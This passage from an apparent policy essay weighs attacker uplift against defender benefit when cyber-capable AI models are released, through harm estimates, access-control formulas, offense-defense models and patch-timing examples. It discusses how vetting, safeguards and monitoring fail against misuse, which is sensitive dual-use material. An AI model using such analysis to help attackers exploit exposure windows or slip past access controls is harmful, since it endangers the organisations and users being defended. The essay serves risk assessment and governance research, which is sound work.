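The third reply, which Anthropic gave when it dropped its old commitment, is that rigid promises may bind only careful companies. Attackers could then use a rival's model, while defenders who relied on the careful company would get nothing. Early safety policies tried to address this with escape clauses. Williams and Freund trace the history of Anthropic's clause. The 2023 version allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor being about to cause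 a global catastrophe. The second version was broader and applied if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic said that it would then invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government.

This kind of escape clause answers the critics better than a general appeal to benefits because it states what event would release the company from its promise and what the company would do next. Outsiders can often check whether a rival has released a comparable model with weaker safeguards. But a company that copies a careless rival's speed and protections is no longer careful, and two companies could each cite the other as they relaxed their own protections. Stelling and colleagues warn that standards may fall collectively when several developers measure their risk against competitors. Even a well-written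 clause depends on the company keeping it. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic can change its policy at any time, which leaves readers relying on trust.

These replies are a good defence of considering benefits. They do not defend a company that refuses to say what the benefits are.

### What would make a benefit claim testable

A company could answer most of the objection by writing its claim so that it could turn out to be false. That takes six things:

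- **Named beneficiaries.** The company lists the people or organisations it expects to help. "Defenders" is too broad, since a bank's gain could hide a hospital's loss.
- **A measured quantity.** The measure should track protection as closely as possible, such as the share of flaws repaired within a month.
- **A baseline.** The company says what would have happened to the same people without the release.
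- **A date.** After it, supporters can no longer say that the benefit is still on its way.
- **A result that would reverse the decision.** The company says in advance which outcome would make it narrow access, and how quickly.
- **An independent judge.** Someone who does not profit from the release has the data and announces the result.

Anthropic's report that Project Glasswing's first partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws meets some of these conditions, since many of the partners are known and the number is a measurement. But finding a flaw protects no one until it is repaired, and readers can't tell from the figure alone how many flaws the partners would have found with older tools. Anthropic also didn't say what number would have counted as a failure.

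A better claim might read as follows. All the details are invented.

> We expect wider access to this model to help the volunteers who maintain the 400 open-source libraries listed in the annex repair their software faster. None of these libraries has paid security staff. An outside laboratory will find one severe flaw in each library and report it privately on 1 March. The 200 maintainers chosen by lot will receive access to the model that day, and the other 200 will receive it on 1 June. We predict that by 31 March the first group will have published working repairs for at least 60 per cent of their flaws, compared with about 40 per cent for the second group. If the first group's lead is less than 10 percentage points, we will withdraw this claim and return to the previous access rules within 14 days. A security foundation that receives no money from us will choose the auditor, who will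 publish the result by 30 April.

The lottery provides a baseline that a comparison of March with February would lack, since a change in the flaws or in the maintainers' free time could explain a difference between the months. With 200 flaws in each group and a normal repair rate of 40 per cent, chance alone would give the first group a lead of 10 points or more only about one time in 50. The test uses the outside laboratory's flaws because a maintainer with a good model will find additional ones, and counting every open flaw could make the most diligent maintainers look the worst.

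The trial would measure only one part of defender benefit. It would not show whether users installed the repairs, whether criminals would have exploited those flaws, or how much attackers would gain from general release. The delay would also leave half the maintainers with a reported flaw and no help from the model for three months, which some people would consider wrong. The laboratory could reduce that harm by keeping every report secret and supplying a repair itself as soon as the 30 days ended.

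The reversal condition is useful only if the company can reverse its decision. A company cannot recall open weights once they are released, so a benefit claim about them has to pass its test beforehand, while access is still limited.

### Two government precedents

Governments have weighed similar benefits before. When American intelligence agencies discover a zero-day, they have to choose between telling the software's maker, so that everyone gets a fix, and keeping the flaw secret to spy on the software's users. They make this choice through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose charter the White House published in November 2017.

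Under the charter, an agency that finds a flaw submits it for review by about ten departments and agencies. They include the CIA and the Defense Department, which may want to use the flaw, and Homeland Security, Commerce and the Treasury, which have more reason to want it fixed. They are meant to consider how widely people use the software, how likely others are to discover the flaw, whether users would install a patch, and how valuable the flaw is for intelligence. If they cannot agree, they vote. If they keep a flaw secret, they have to reconsider that decision every year.

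The US government's process for deciding whether to disclose software flaws has two features that AI companies' procedures mostly lack. People who speak for defenders take part in the decision, and a decision against them expires unless the group renews it. The process is much weaker on independence and measurement. The National Security Agency, which has an obvious interest in keeping flaws secret, runs the secretariat. Under the charter, the group decides by judgement rather than by a measured result. The first figures the government published, for 2023, gave the number of flaws it had disclosed, 39, but not the number it had kept secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether the decisions favour disclosure or secrecy.

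The assessment of gain-of-function research was slower and much more public. In October 2014 the US government paused new funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses spread more easily or cause worse disease. Supporters said the work would help with vaccines and surveillance, while critics feared a laboratory accident could start a pandemic. The National Institutes of Health commissioned a private company, Gryphon Scientific, to analyse the risks and benefits, and an advisory board used the analysis to make recommendations in 2016. The government lifted the pause in December 2017 and introduced a review for the most dangerous proposals.

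Gryphon estimated the risk of accidents with numerical models, mostly by comparing altered viruses with natural ones. It assessed the benefits in words, partly by interviewing experts. In assessing benefits, it also asked whether scientists could get the same knowledge more safely, and companies could ask the same question. Under the 2017 rules, a project could be funded only if its benefits justified its risks and no safer method would answer its question equally well.

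Under that condition, a company considering general release of a cyber model would have to compare it with the best safer option, such as vetted access or a service that supplies patches without exposing the model, and count only the additional benefit. Many of the claimed benefits to defenders would be considerably smaller, because vetted access already provides part of them.

| Condition | Vulnerabilities Equities Process | Gain-of-function assessment |
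|---|---|---|
| Named beneficiaries | Partly: users of the affected software | Broad: public health and science |
| Measured quantity | Not required | For accident risks, but not for benefits |
| Baseline | Likelihood that others find the flaw | Natural viruses and safer methods |
| Date | Yearly review of flaws kept secret | None for the benefits to appear |
| Result that reverses the decision | None fixed in advance | None fixed in advance |
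| Independent judge | No, but agencies with opposing interests | Outside analysts and advisers, with officials deciding |

Neither institution specified in advance what result would prove a benefit claim wrong. The gain-of-function assessment took more than three years, during which a company might release many models. It did not settle the matter, since an executive order in May 2025 again suspended federal funding for dangerous research of this kind until officials wrote a new policy. The equities process is quicker because it deals with one flaw at a time, and it is the better pattern for decisions about particular users and functions, which a company can revisit. General release of a powerful model is closer to the gain-of-function case, where outsiders examined the evidence before the work resumed.

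### What laws and audits require

No current law or published audit standard requires an AI developer to prove that a claimed defender benefit is real, though some laws and standards require parts of what a testable claim would need.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a model. It forbids materially false or misleading statements about that risk or how the company manages it, but an inflated claim about help for defenders would not clearly count as either kind of statement. Stelling and colleagues note that a company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports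 an accusation that OpenAI broke the law and its own safety commitments by releasing a coding model. Such accusations are harder to prove when the framework is loosely worded.

SB 53 also requires a company that materially changes its framework to publish the change and a justification within 30 days. That requirement could have exposed revisions made to suit a particular model, but OpenAI has designated its *Frontier Governance Framework* as the document that satisfies the law. When it published that document in May, OpenAI (2026) said the *Preparedness Framework* remained the foundation of its approach. The duty to justify changes therefore appears to cover the *Frontier Governance Framework* but not the *Preparedness Framework*, which OpenAI applied to Astra and now intends to rewrite.

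New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and later amended to resemble California's law, is due to take effect in January 2027. Like that law, it requires a published framework, but it sets a shorter deadline for reporting safety incidents. The version the legislature first passed would have prohibited releasing a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", but the amendments removed that prohibition. Under the original version, a company defending a release might have had to produce evidence of benefit, because courts often consider the value of an activity when they decide whether its risks are reasonable.

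The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to requiring companies to name a result that would reverse their decision. Companies that sign it may proceed with a model only if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable. They must explain that conclusion to the EU's AI Office and describe foreseeable conditions in which it would no longer hold. OpenAI's framework repeats this duty. But the conclusion concerns risk, and OpenAI's method for accepting risk does not mention benefits. If a company cited defender benefit in its explanation, its list of conditions should logically include the benefit failing to appear. The Code also calls for independent evaluators in many cases, though their task is to test the model for danger.

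The audits due under the White House accord of September 2026 are too new to judge. Their standards could require auditors to check any benefit a company cites when deciding to release a model. If the standards cover only internal controls, an auditor could confirm that a company had followed its own procedure without checking whether defenders gained anything.

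## Whether gains and harms can be put on one scale

A company that states its expected benefit to defenders in measurable terms still has to compare that benefit with the harm attackers would do. The obvious common scale is money. The net harm would be the damage a release would add each year minus the damage it would help people avoid. Several research groups have estimated the added damage, but few have tried to estimate the avoided damage.

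### The full calculation

As before, the expected yearly harm from one route of attack, such as phishing or ransomware, is N × P × h: attempts, times the chance of success, times the harm per success. If N′, P′ and h′ are the values once everyone can use a new model, the gross harm from general release is

U = Σ (N′ × P′ × h′ − N × P × h)

where Σ means adding up the results for every route. With B again for the harm that defenders avoid under general release, and x and y for the shares of U and B that remain under some other form of release,

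net harm = xU − yB

With ordinary public access, x and y are both 1. Open weights can raise x above 1, because attackers can remove the safeguards and build the model into their own tools. Open weights can also raise y above 1, because defenders can analyse evidence that a hosted model would refuse to handle, as Hugging Face's investigators did.

### What attackers would add

Anterola and colleagues calculate U for a model with the abilities of Mythos Preview. They start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year without AI, and divide that cost among ten attack routes and five tiers of attacker. They then estimate how many extra attempts AI would prompt on each route and how often those attempts would succeed.

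In their figures, criminals make 80 million attempts a year to take over accounts by phishing. One in ten succeeds and does $10,000 of damage, or $80 billion in total. AI adds another 16 million attempts, of which 12 per cent succeed, adding $19.2 billion. Criminals also make 50,000 attempts a year to break into large companies and hold their systems to ransom. Half succeed and do $4 million of damage each, or $100 billion in total. AI adds 5,000 attempts, of which 60 per cent succeed, adding $12 billion. The 60 per cent is the share of runs in which Mythos Preview completed a cyber range.

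| Attackers | Existing yearly damage | Damage added by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Low-skill criminals (two lowest tiers) | $260 billion | $49.65 billion |
| Skilled criminals (third tier) | $150 billion | $18.00 billion |
| Elite groups and governments (two highest tiers) | $90 billion | $0.25 billion |
| Total | $500 billion | $67.90 billion |

Anterola and colleagues set defender benefit to zero and acknowledge that this makes their damage estimate a gross figure. To test how much this matters, they reduce the added damage from low-skill attacks, where they believe AI defences are most mature. Reductions of 25, 50 and 75 per cent lower the total to about $55.5 billion, $43.1 billion and $30.7 billion, and removing those attacks entirely lowers it to $18.25 billion. Even then, the estimated damage from public access is more than 18 times their reference point of $1 billion, a damage figure they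 take from California's SB 53.

The total is an upper bound only with respect to defence. It includes the extra attempts caused by AI but assumes that existing attackers succeed no more often than before. If 12 per cent of all phishing attempts succeeded, the added damage from phishing would be $35.2 billion instead of $19.2 billion. The same change on every attack route used by the three lower tiers would raise the total to about $164 billion.

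### How far access limits would have to go

To bring $67.9 billion down to $1 billion, a company would have to let through no more than 1/67.9 of the added harm, or about 1.5 per cent. Anterola and colleagues estimate what different forms of release let through with the formula

x = A × C × T × D + L

Here A is the share of attackers who get access, C is how much of the model's ability the safeguards leave them, T is how much they can do in a given time, D is how often monitoring misses them, and L is an allowance for leaks.

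A public service with safety filters is assumed to let through about 58 per cent of the harm, which is far too much. Trusted access is assumed to let through less than half of one per cent, mainly because vetting excludes nearly all the low-skill criminals, who account for most of the harm. It works less well against governments, whose agents can pose as legitimate customers, so the assumed share rises from 0.1 per cent for the lowest tier of attacker to 9 per cent for the highest.

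The 1.5 per cent target also depends on the rest of the calculation. If defenders neutralised every low-skill attack, a company could let through 5.5 per cent of what remained. Anterola and colleagues present the target as something for auditors to check and don't claim that any company meets it. An auditor would need to know how often false identities pass vetting, how often jailbreaks succeed and how often criminals take over approved accounts.

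### Harm that exists without AI

The reductions of 25, 50 and 75 per cent apply only to harm that AI adds. On that definition of benefit, even a perfect defence would only bring net harm to zero, so a release could never make the world more secure. But defenders with a capable model can also fix flaws that criminals exploit without AI, which would reduce the existing $500 billion.

Anterola and colleagues do not make this comparison, but it takes only one division to get from their figures to a break-even point:

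67.9 ÷ 500 = 13.6 per cent

If public access led defenders to cut existing damage by 13.6 per cent, their gain would cancel the $67.9 billion of added harm from attackers. With the same added harm, a 5 per cent cut would leave a net harm of $42.9 billion a year, and a 20 per cent cut would leave a net benefit of $32.1 billion a year. The break-even percentage is the same for any baseline, because the added harm is proportional to the baseline.

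The last column of this table applies the same division to the other forms of release.

| Form of release | Share of harm let through | Added gross harm per year | Cut in existing damage that would cancel it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | 200% | $135.8 billion | 27.2% |
| Public access | 100% | $67.9 billion | 13.6% |
| Public access with safety filters | 58% | $39.3 billion | 7.9% |
| Trusted access | 0.5% | $0.32 billion | 0.06% |

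Breaking even is a low standard for public access if trusted access is also available. Suppose, as an invented example, that vetted defenders alone could cut existing damage by 5 per cent. Trusted access would then leave the world about $24.7 billion a year better off. Public access would have to cut existing damage by 18.5 per cent to do as well.

The break-even point also depends on what the $500 billion includes. The figure comes from *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026), which reviews 27 earlier estimates and builds its own from surveys of victims in Britain and the United States and data on security spending. It consists of about $200 billion in losses to individuals, $200 billion in losses and repair costs to businesses, and $100 billion spent on defence.

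Security spending is a cost of cybercrime, but patching a flaw does not directly recover it. If the $100 billion spent on security is excluded, defenders would have to cut the remaining damage by 17 per cent to gain $50 billion. Much of what individuals lose goes to fraudsters who persuade them to send money, and a model that repairs software can do little about that. If only businesses benefited, their losses would have to fall by about 34 per cent. If cheaper security counts as a benefit, however, halving the cost of defence would provide the $50 billion even if attackers did as much damage as before. Counting security spending also has the odd effect that a hospital adds to the measured cost of cybercrime when it buys better protection.

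Lukosiute and colleagues leave out harms that are hard to measure, including stolen intellectual property, business lost during an outage, and death or illness when a hospital's systems fail. A dollar total built on their baseline therefore omits some of the harms that matter most to people who favour strict thresholds, as well as the benefit of defenders preventing those harms. Including deaths in the total would require putting a dollar value on a life. Anterola and colleagues avoid that choice in their work on biological weapons by counting casualties instead of dollars.

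### Weak points in the harm estimate

Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that little evidence supports their inputs. The baseline has a 90 per cent confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and every dollar figure scales with it. At the low end, public access adds $13.6 billion, still well above the reference. At the high end, trusted access adds $0.63 billion, uncomfortably close to the reference. The 1.5 per cent target becomes 7.4 per cent at the low end and 0.7 per cent at the high end.

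These checks vary only the baseline. The researchers chose the figures for the ten routes so that they add up to $500 billion, and they describe the large share they assign to low-skill attacks as a modelling choice. They also chose the shares that each form of release lets through, and they give no source for them. If trusted access let through a little over three times as much as they assume, its figure would exceed $1 billion on the central baseline.

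A less obvious problem is that their estimate for skilled criminals uses a 60 per cent success rate from the cyber range, which had no defenders. When they instead multiply the chances of completing each stage of an intrusion, using earlier research on ransomware, they get 8.4 per cent. They leave this sevenfold gap as an open question. With the lower rate, the damage that remains after removing all low-skill attacks would be about $2.8 billion instead of $18.25 billion, and on the lowest baseline it would be under $1 billion. This weakens their claim that public access would exceed the reference even without low-skill attacks.

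The estimate may be too low for elite attacks. Anterola and colleagues assume that AI would draw less skilled people into attacks using zero-days and that only 1 per cent of their attempts would succeed, compared with 20 per cent for existing attackers. They published these assumptions in July 2026, before OpenAI rated Astra as Critical. If AI-assisted attempts with zero-days and through software suppliers succeeded as often as existing ones, these two routes would add $3 billion instead of $0.24 billion. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* also points to larger figures. It estimates that worms (programs that spread from machine to machine by themselves) that damage data would plausibly add billions of dollars of harm a year if AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled attackers to write the best kind of exploit.

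The $1 billion reference is a poor match for any of these totals, because in SB 53 it refers to damage from a single incident, whereas Anterola and colleagues add up a year of mostly small crimes. They acknowledge this and use the figure only to indicate an order of magnitude. But Lukosiute and colleagues point out that a 0.2 per cent rise in existing cybercrime would reach $1 billion. By Anterola's method, a model that never completed the cyber range would still add $49.9 billion. A model that helps people write phishing emails would therefore exceed a limit of $1 billion a year, as would one that can take over a company's network, so the limit would be nearly useless for telling them apart.

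### When attack and defence depend on each other

Subtracting defender benefit (B) from attacker uplift (U) is simple only if the two can be estimated separately, which is difficult when an attack's success depends on the quality of the defence. One way to represent this dependence is a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked variables in which the probability of each variable's possible states depends on the variables that feed into it.

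Jackson and colleagues propose using these networks for cyber thresholds and sketch one for phishing. Some of its variables concern attack, such as how well an AI writes, and others concern defence, such as how well a company filters its email. Together they determine the probability that an employee opens a malicious message. Suppose, with invented figures, that employees open messages at these rates:

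| | Ordinary phishing message | AI-written phishing message |
|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 10% | 30% |
| Strong filter | 2% | 4% |

Suppose half of all companies have strong filters, and employees open 6 per cent of attackers' ordinary messages and 17 per cent of their AI-written ones. Attackers who switch to AI then gain 11 percentage points. If defenders use the same model to bring strong filters to 90 per cent of companies, the rate for ordinary messages falls from 6 to 2.8 per cent, a benefit of 3.2 points. Subtracting 3.2 from 11 gives a net rise of 7.8 points. But when both changes happen together, employees open 6.6 per cent of messages, so the actual net rise is 0.6 points.

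Strong filters prevent more harm when attacks are better, so the subtraction fails unless a company measures defender benefit against attackers who also have the model. The break-even figure of 13.6 per cent needs a similar correction. If the measures that reduce existing damage also reduced AI-enabled damage by the same proportion, cutting the combined total by 12 per cent would be enough to break even.

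A network also lets researchers update every estimate with new evidence and find which defensive measure would lower the risk most. Jackson and colleagues include defence in their sample threshold, which a model could cross by changing attackers' methods in ways that outpace defenders' ability to block attacks and recover from them. This is close to Meta's approach, and it lets a company account for defence without putting a dollar value on everything defenders gain.

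The method is far from ready for release decisions. Jackson and colleagues built only small illustrative networks, and they found no standard way to turn a model's test results into probabilities. For example, in one phishing experiment they reviewed, 54 per cent of people clicked on links in messages from a fully automated system, compared with 12 per cent for traditional phishing. In the same research, an AI model detected 97.25 per cent of phishing messages with no false alarms. To combine these results, a developer would have to know how many companies use a detector that good. The researchers add that even with exact probabilities, a society would still have to decide how much risk to tolerate.

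Barrett, Murray and colleagues (2025) went further on the attack side in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They built nine models of different kinds of attack, and used human experts and experts simulated by language models to translate benchmark scores into changes at each stage of an attack. They found that AI makes attacks more effective, faster and able to reach more targets. Their work could improve estimates of U, but a company would still need a comparable study of defenders.

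### Models that include defender benefit

A few researchers have included defenders in their calculations from the start. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models a contest between an attacker and a defender over up to three software flaws, played in 48 weekly rounds. In each round, the attacker can try to find a flaw, build an exploit or use one, while the defender can try to find a flaw, write a patch, test it or release it. A better AI model raises the chance of success at most of these steps. The damage from each attack is proportional to the share of machines that are still unpatched.

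The result is a score called defender welfare, a negative number that moves towards zero as losses fall. When both sides move from GPT-4o, from 2024, to Mythos Preview, the score changes from −13.79 to −13.22, so losses fall by about 4 per cent. The frequency of attacks, however, rises by about a quarter, from 0.27 to 0.34. Someone who counted only attacks would therefore conclude that the better model had made things worse, even though losses fell slightly. If only the defender has Mythos Preview and the attacker has the model before it, the score improves to −9.47.

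These scores can't be used directly in the dollar calculation. Landolt and colleagues set the weekly damage from a fully exposed flaw at one unit but don't give that unit a dollar value. Their chances of success are estimates that GPT-5.1 made from benchmark results while simulating five experts. They also consider only software flaws, which excludes most of the phishing and fraud behind the $67.9 billion.

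Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, counts a wider range of benefits and compares four ways of releasing a model. The value of each to society is

W = ∫ e^(−ρt) [b(t) − H(t)] dt − I

where b(t) is the benefit at time t from things like privacy, competition and local control, and H(t) is the expected harm at that time. Defenders' use of the model enters the equation by reducing H(t). The integral adds up the difference between benefit and harm over all future time, and ρ sets how much less later years count. I is a one-time cost, mainly for the fact that nobody can recall open weights.

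Commey calculated W for 2,048 combinations of 13 inputs. Open weights with safeguards was the best option in 43.6 per cent of them. A period of access for selected defenders followed by open release was best in 31.3 per cent, controlled access in 18.3 per cent, and open weights with minimal restrictions in 6.8 per cent. Commey chose the inputs to illustrate the argument, so these shares are not probabilities. Controlled access was best in 7.7 per cent of cases when the input ranges were narrower and in 32.3 per cent when they were wider.

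The result also depended heavily on how benefit was defined. Controlled access came out best in 31.5 per cent of cases when Commey gave little weight to the wider benefits of release, but in only 6.5 per cent when those benefits counted heavily. A company could therefore change the recommended policy by adjusting this weight, without changing any estimate of how well defenders protect themselves. Commey also lists six quantities that nobody has measured, including how long defenders take to turn access into working protection and how much security improves when more people take part.

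Linder and colleagues suggest using their scores for single requests to estimate a model's total defensive value. A developer would combine the scores for defensive benefit and legitimate use, and could give extra weight to difficult tasks that less expert defenders could not do alone. This is more practical than forecasting the behaviour of all the world's defenders, but it measures only the help a model offers. To estimate avoided harm, the developer would also need to know how often people act on the answers.

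### What the sums can decide

The dollar calculation is most useful for comparing forms of release. Anterola and colleagues estimate that public access adds about 200 times as much gross harm as trusted access. If trusted access let through ten times as much harm as they assume, it would add $3.2 billion and fail their test, so a company could not call the remaining risk acceptable. Trusted access would still be the safer option in gross terms, with less than a twentieth of the harm of public access.

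On these figures, a company that defends public access to a model like Mythos Preview on grounds of net effect would have to show that defenders could reduce existing damage by something like 13.6 per cent. The calculation cannot establish whether they would. Lukosiute and colleagues think the overall effect of AI on cybercrime could be positive, but say that confirming this would take better models and data. Current data on cybercrime are so incomplete that researchers could not directly detect a gradual rise or fall caused by AI, even after it had happened. Lukosiute and colleagues suggest watching for narrower signs, such as AI-generated code in malware and discussion of AI tools on criminal forums.

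Using a common unit also doesn't require adding everything into a single total. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that risk managers should express different risks on comparable scales but need not reduce them to one value, and it warns against "premature closure around simplified risk scores". A company could publish separate estimates of gross harm and defender benefit for banks, hospitals and private individuals, with a range of uncertainty for each estimate. Readers who object to subtracting benefits from harms could then judge the release by gross harm alone, and those who accept it could see which groups bear losses that don't show in the total.

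Anterola and colleagues propose requiring stronger safeguards once a model can complete a whole simulated intrusion within a fixed computing budget. This threshold isn't based on dollar values, and they say it would stand even if their harm estimates changed. They use the estimates to explain why that ability matters and to identify the forms of release that need the closest scrutiny.

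## Whether defenders gain before attackers do

A yearly total of harm and benefit doesn't show which comes first. Attackers can use a flaw as soon as they have a working exploit, but defenders gain nothing from finding it until someone has written a patch and the owners of the affected machines have installed it. A model that speeds up discovery equally for both sides can therefore raise damage for months and lower it afterwards, so adding up only the first year may lead to the opposite verdict from adding up five.

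### From discovery to installation

A flaw in the image library could go unnoticed for years. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a 2017 RAND study by Ablon and Bogart, found that the zero-days held by one group of exploit writers stayed out of public knowledge for 6.9 years on average. AI has made discovery much faster. In *The Defender's Window*, OpenAI's president, Brockman, describes asking a publicly available OpenAI model to check a simple personal website. In about 15 minutes the model listed 13 weaknesses, many of them probably harmless on their own, and it spent the next hour fixing them.

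The finder reports the flaw to the library's maintainer, who has to work out whether it is real and whether someone else has already reported it. OpenAI's *The defender’s window is closing* gives figures from a search of the company's own systems involving more than 250 people. Of the findings, 37 per cent were duplicates, and OpenAI could reproduce only 19.5 per cent on running software. After that check, false alarms fell to 0.81 per cent. A volunteer without such test environments has to do most of this sorting by hand.

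Then the maintainer writes a patch. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for zero-days, has traditionally given software makers 90 days to fix a flaw before it publishes the details. OpenAI closed 53 urgent or high-priority issues on the first day of its search, and it later had to withdraw only 0.53 per cent of its fixes. But the fixes were mostly to services that OpenAI runs itself, where customers don't have to install anything.

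Once the maintainer releases the patch, attackers can study it to find the flaw. Users used to have some time to install the patch before attackers had a working exploit. The exploit writers in the RAND study finished more than 70 per cent of their exploits within 31 days. Governments now assume users have much less time. Fadilpašić (2026), in *CISA warns hackers are exploiting this max severity GitLab flaw*, reports that in September the US cybersecurity agency CISA gave government agencies three days to patch a flaw in GitLab, which companies use to store and build their code.

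Installing the fix is often the slowest step. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) cites a British government survey in which only 32 per cent of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. The blog post *Vulnerabilities and exploits* reports that software makers and researchers published about 48,000 vulnerabilities in 2025. It adds that many organisations have a backlog of tens of thousands of unpatched vulnerabilities and take several weeks on average to fix one. OpenAI also found that some fixes its engineers had approved were not running on all its machines.

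If AI speeds up both patch development and exploit development but not installation, users can be exposed to attack for longer. Suppose, with invented figures, that a maintainer takes 60 days to patch the image library, attackers take 21 days to turn the published patch into an exploit, and a hospital installs the patch 30 days after its release. The hospital is exposed to the exploit for 9 days. If AI cuts the maintainer's work to 10 days and the attackers' to 1 day while the hospital still takes 30, the hospital installs the patch 50 days sooner but is exposed for 29 days.

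The result is different if attackers already had the flaw when the maintainer learned of it. In that case the hospital was exposed for 90 days without AI and is exposed for 40 with it. If p is the chance that attackers already had the flaw, the expected number of days of exposure is

without AI: 90p + 9(1 − p)

with AI: 40p + 29(1 − p)

The two are equal when p is about 29 per cent. Faster discovery and patching reduce the hospital's risk if p is above that and increase it if p is below. The true break-even point is probably higher, because a day of exposure to a published flaw is more dangerous than a day of exposure to a secret one. An intelligence agency tends to use a secret flaw sparingly, while criminals use a published one against anybody who has not patched.

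### A model in which attackers gain first

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, ask what happens when both sides search harder. They count the zero-days an attacker acquires, meaning flaws that the attacker has found and the defenders have not. "Defenders" here means everyone who wants the software patched. If the software contains N flaws, and the two sides put in enough effort to find A and D of them, the expected number of zero-days is

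E[S] = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

The number of zero-days an attacker can expect to have is the number of flaws the attacker finds multiplied by the share of flaws that defenders have missed. Suppose there are 100 flaws. If each side finds 10, the attacker can expect 9 zero-days, because the two sides will rarely find the same ones. If each finds 50, the attacker can expect 25. If each finds 90, the attacker can expect 9 again, and if each finds all 100, the attacker has none. When both sides find the same number of flaws, the attacker's expected zero-days therefore rise until each side finds half of the flaws, then fall.

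The reversal follows from three simplifying assumptions: the two sides find flaws independently, nobody introduces new flaws during the period, and each unit of effort uncovers the same number of flaws until none are left. Garfinkel and Dafoe report that the pattern still holds if effort brings diminishing returns or the two sides tend to find the same flaws. Overlap helps defenders, since a flaw that both sides find is not a zero-day. Such overlap may be common when both sides run the same AI model on the same code.

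The assumption about new flaws matters more. Programmers keep adding code, so defenders have to find flaws faster than programmers create them. AI could make this harder by producing much more code, or easier by producing better code. Brockman writes that OpenAI has begun training models specifically to write secure code.

Defenders also have to afford a search of their whole network, whereas an attacker can spend the same money on one promising part. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, warns that the most powerful AI needs more and more computing power to run. If defenders cannot pay for full coverage, they may never reach the point where they gain. OpenAI's open letter, *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, suggests using cheaper models for broad coverage and keeping the best ones for the hardest problems. That would help if the cheaper models find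 most of the vulnerabilities that matter.

The model also treats a flaw as closed from the moment a defender finds it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, models the race between patching and exploitation as a separate problem. The delay can be added to Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula in a simple way. Let q be the share of the flaws known to defenders that a particular organisation has patched by the time an attacker arrives. If both sides find x flaws, the number the attacker can use against that organisation is

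x × (1 − q × x / N)

With 100 flaws, this gives:

| Share of known flaws patched | Each side finds 10 | Each side finds 50 | Each side finds 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 9 | 25 | 0 |
| 90% | 9.1 | 27.5 | 10 |
| 50% | 9.5 | 37.5 | 50 |
| 30% | 9.7 | 42.5 | 70 |

An organisation that patches half of the known flaws or fewer never reaches a turning point and keeps getting worse off as both sides find more flaws. The formula overestimates how well defenders do because it ignores what attackers learn from the patches.

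Any estimate of how close defenders are to finding every flaw is a guess. *Vulnerabilities and exploits* estimates that Mythos Preview, together with earlier tools, found 70 to 80 per cent of the severe flaws in the code it examined, so no later model will find as many old flaws there. Its reasoning is that severe flaws are usually easy to see for anyone who reads the right lines, and that nobody had searched most of this code before. The estimate is one person's judgement and doesn't cover unscanned software. Astra later found two zero-days in V8, which is consistent with the estimate but shows that an attacker may need only a few of the remaining flaws.

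### Older evidence on shared discoveries

Long before AI could find many flaws, researchers tried to measure how often two parties find the same one. The RAND study used 207 exploits that a private research group developed between 2002 and 2016 as a stand-in for a government's secret stock. For each interval, Ablon and Bogart counted how many of the underlying flaws became public, then removed those and added the group's new finds before the next count. Ablon reported at a security conference that the median share becoming public was 5.7 per cent for intervals of a year and 0.87 per cent for intervals of 90 days. Over the whole 14 years, 40 per cent became public. A quarter of the flaws lasted less than 1.51 years and a quarter lasted more than 9.53.

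In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, 5.7 per cent would be a rough value for D/N, the share of all flaws that defenders find in a year. Extra effort on both sides would have favoured attackers until that share reached 50 per cent. To get there, defenders would have had to search about nine times as hard, with attackers increasing their effort in proportion.

Clary (2017), in *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*, notes that the dataset is small and may be unusual. The study also measured how often flaws became public, whereas p in the hospital example is closer to how often a hostile government finds them in secret. The rate of secret discovery could be lower, because rival agencies may search in different places.

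Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) found more overlap in *Taking Stock*. The overall rediscovery rate in their dataset was 12.7 per cent, with product rates ranging from 10.8 per cent for the Chrome browser to 21.9 per cent for recent Android flaws. For both Chrome and Android, more than 60 per cent of rediscoveries came within a month of the first disclosure.

All these rediscovery rates except RAND's 40 per cent over 14 years are below the 29 per cent at which faster patching would begin to protect the invented hospital. But they come from people searching by hand or with older tools. If attackers and defenders can run similar models on the same code, attackers will more often already know about a flaw when its maintainer learns of it. That makes finding and fixing flaws more valuable, even though the rise in attackers' discoveries is itself harmful.

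### What happened when people published flaws

Security researchers have argued for decades about whether to publish flaws immediately, and their studies are the nearest precedent for releasing a model that can find flaws. Rescorla (2005), in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?*, doubted that defensive searching does much good, because attackers are unlikely to have found the same flaws. Rescorla cites earlier work in which the total number of exploits grew roughly with the square root of time since disclosure. By that rule, an organisation that takes 25 days to patch would be unprotected for half of the attacks in the first 100 days.

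Disclosing a security flaw does put pressure on software makers to patch it. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* combines records from CERT, a centre that coordinates responses to security flaws, and the website SecurityFocus. It reports that disclosure made a patch almost two and a half times as likely to appear at any given moment. If that chance stayed constant, a maker that would have taken 50 days to release a patch would take about 20. Makers of open-source software released patches faster than makers of closed software.

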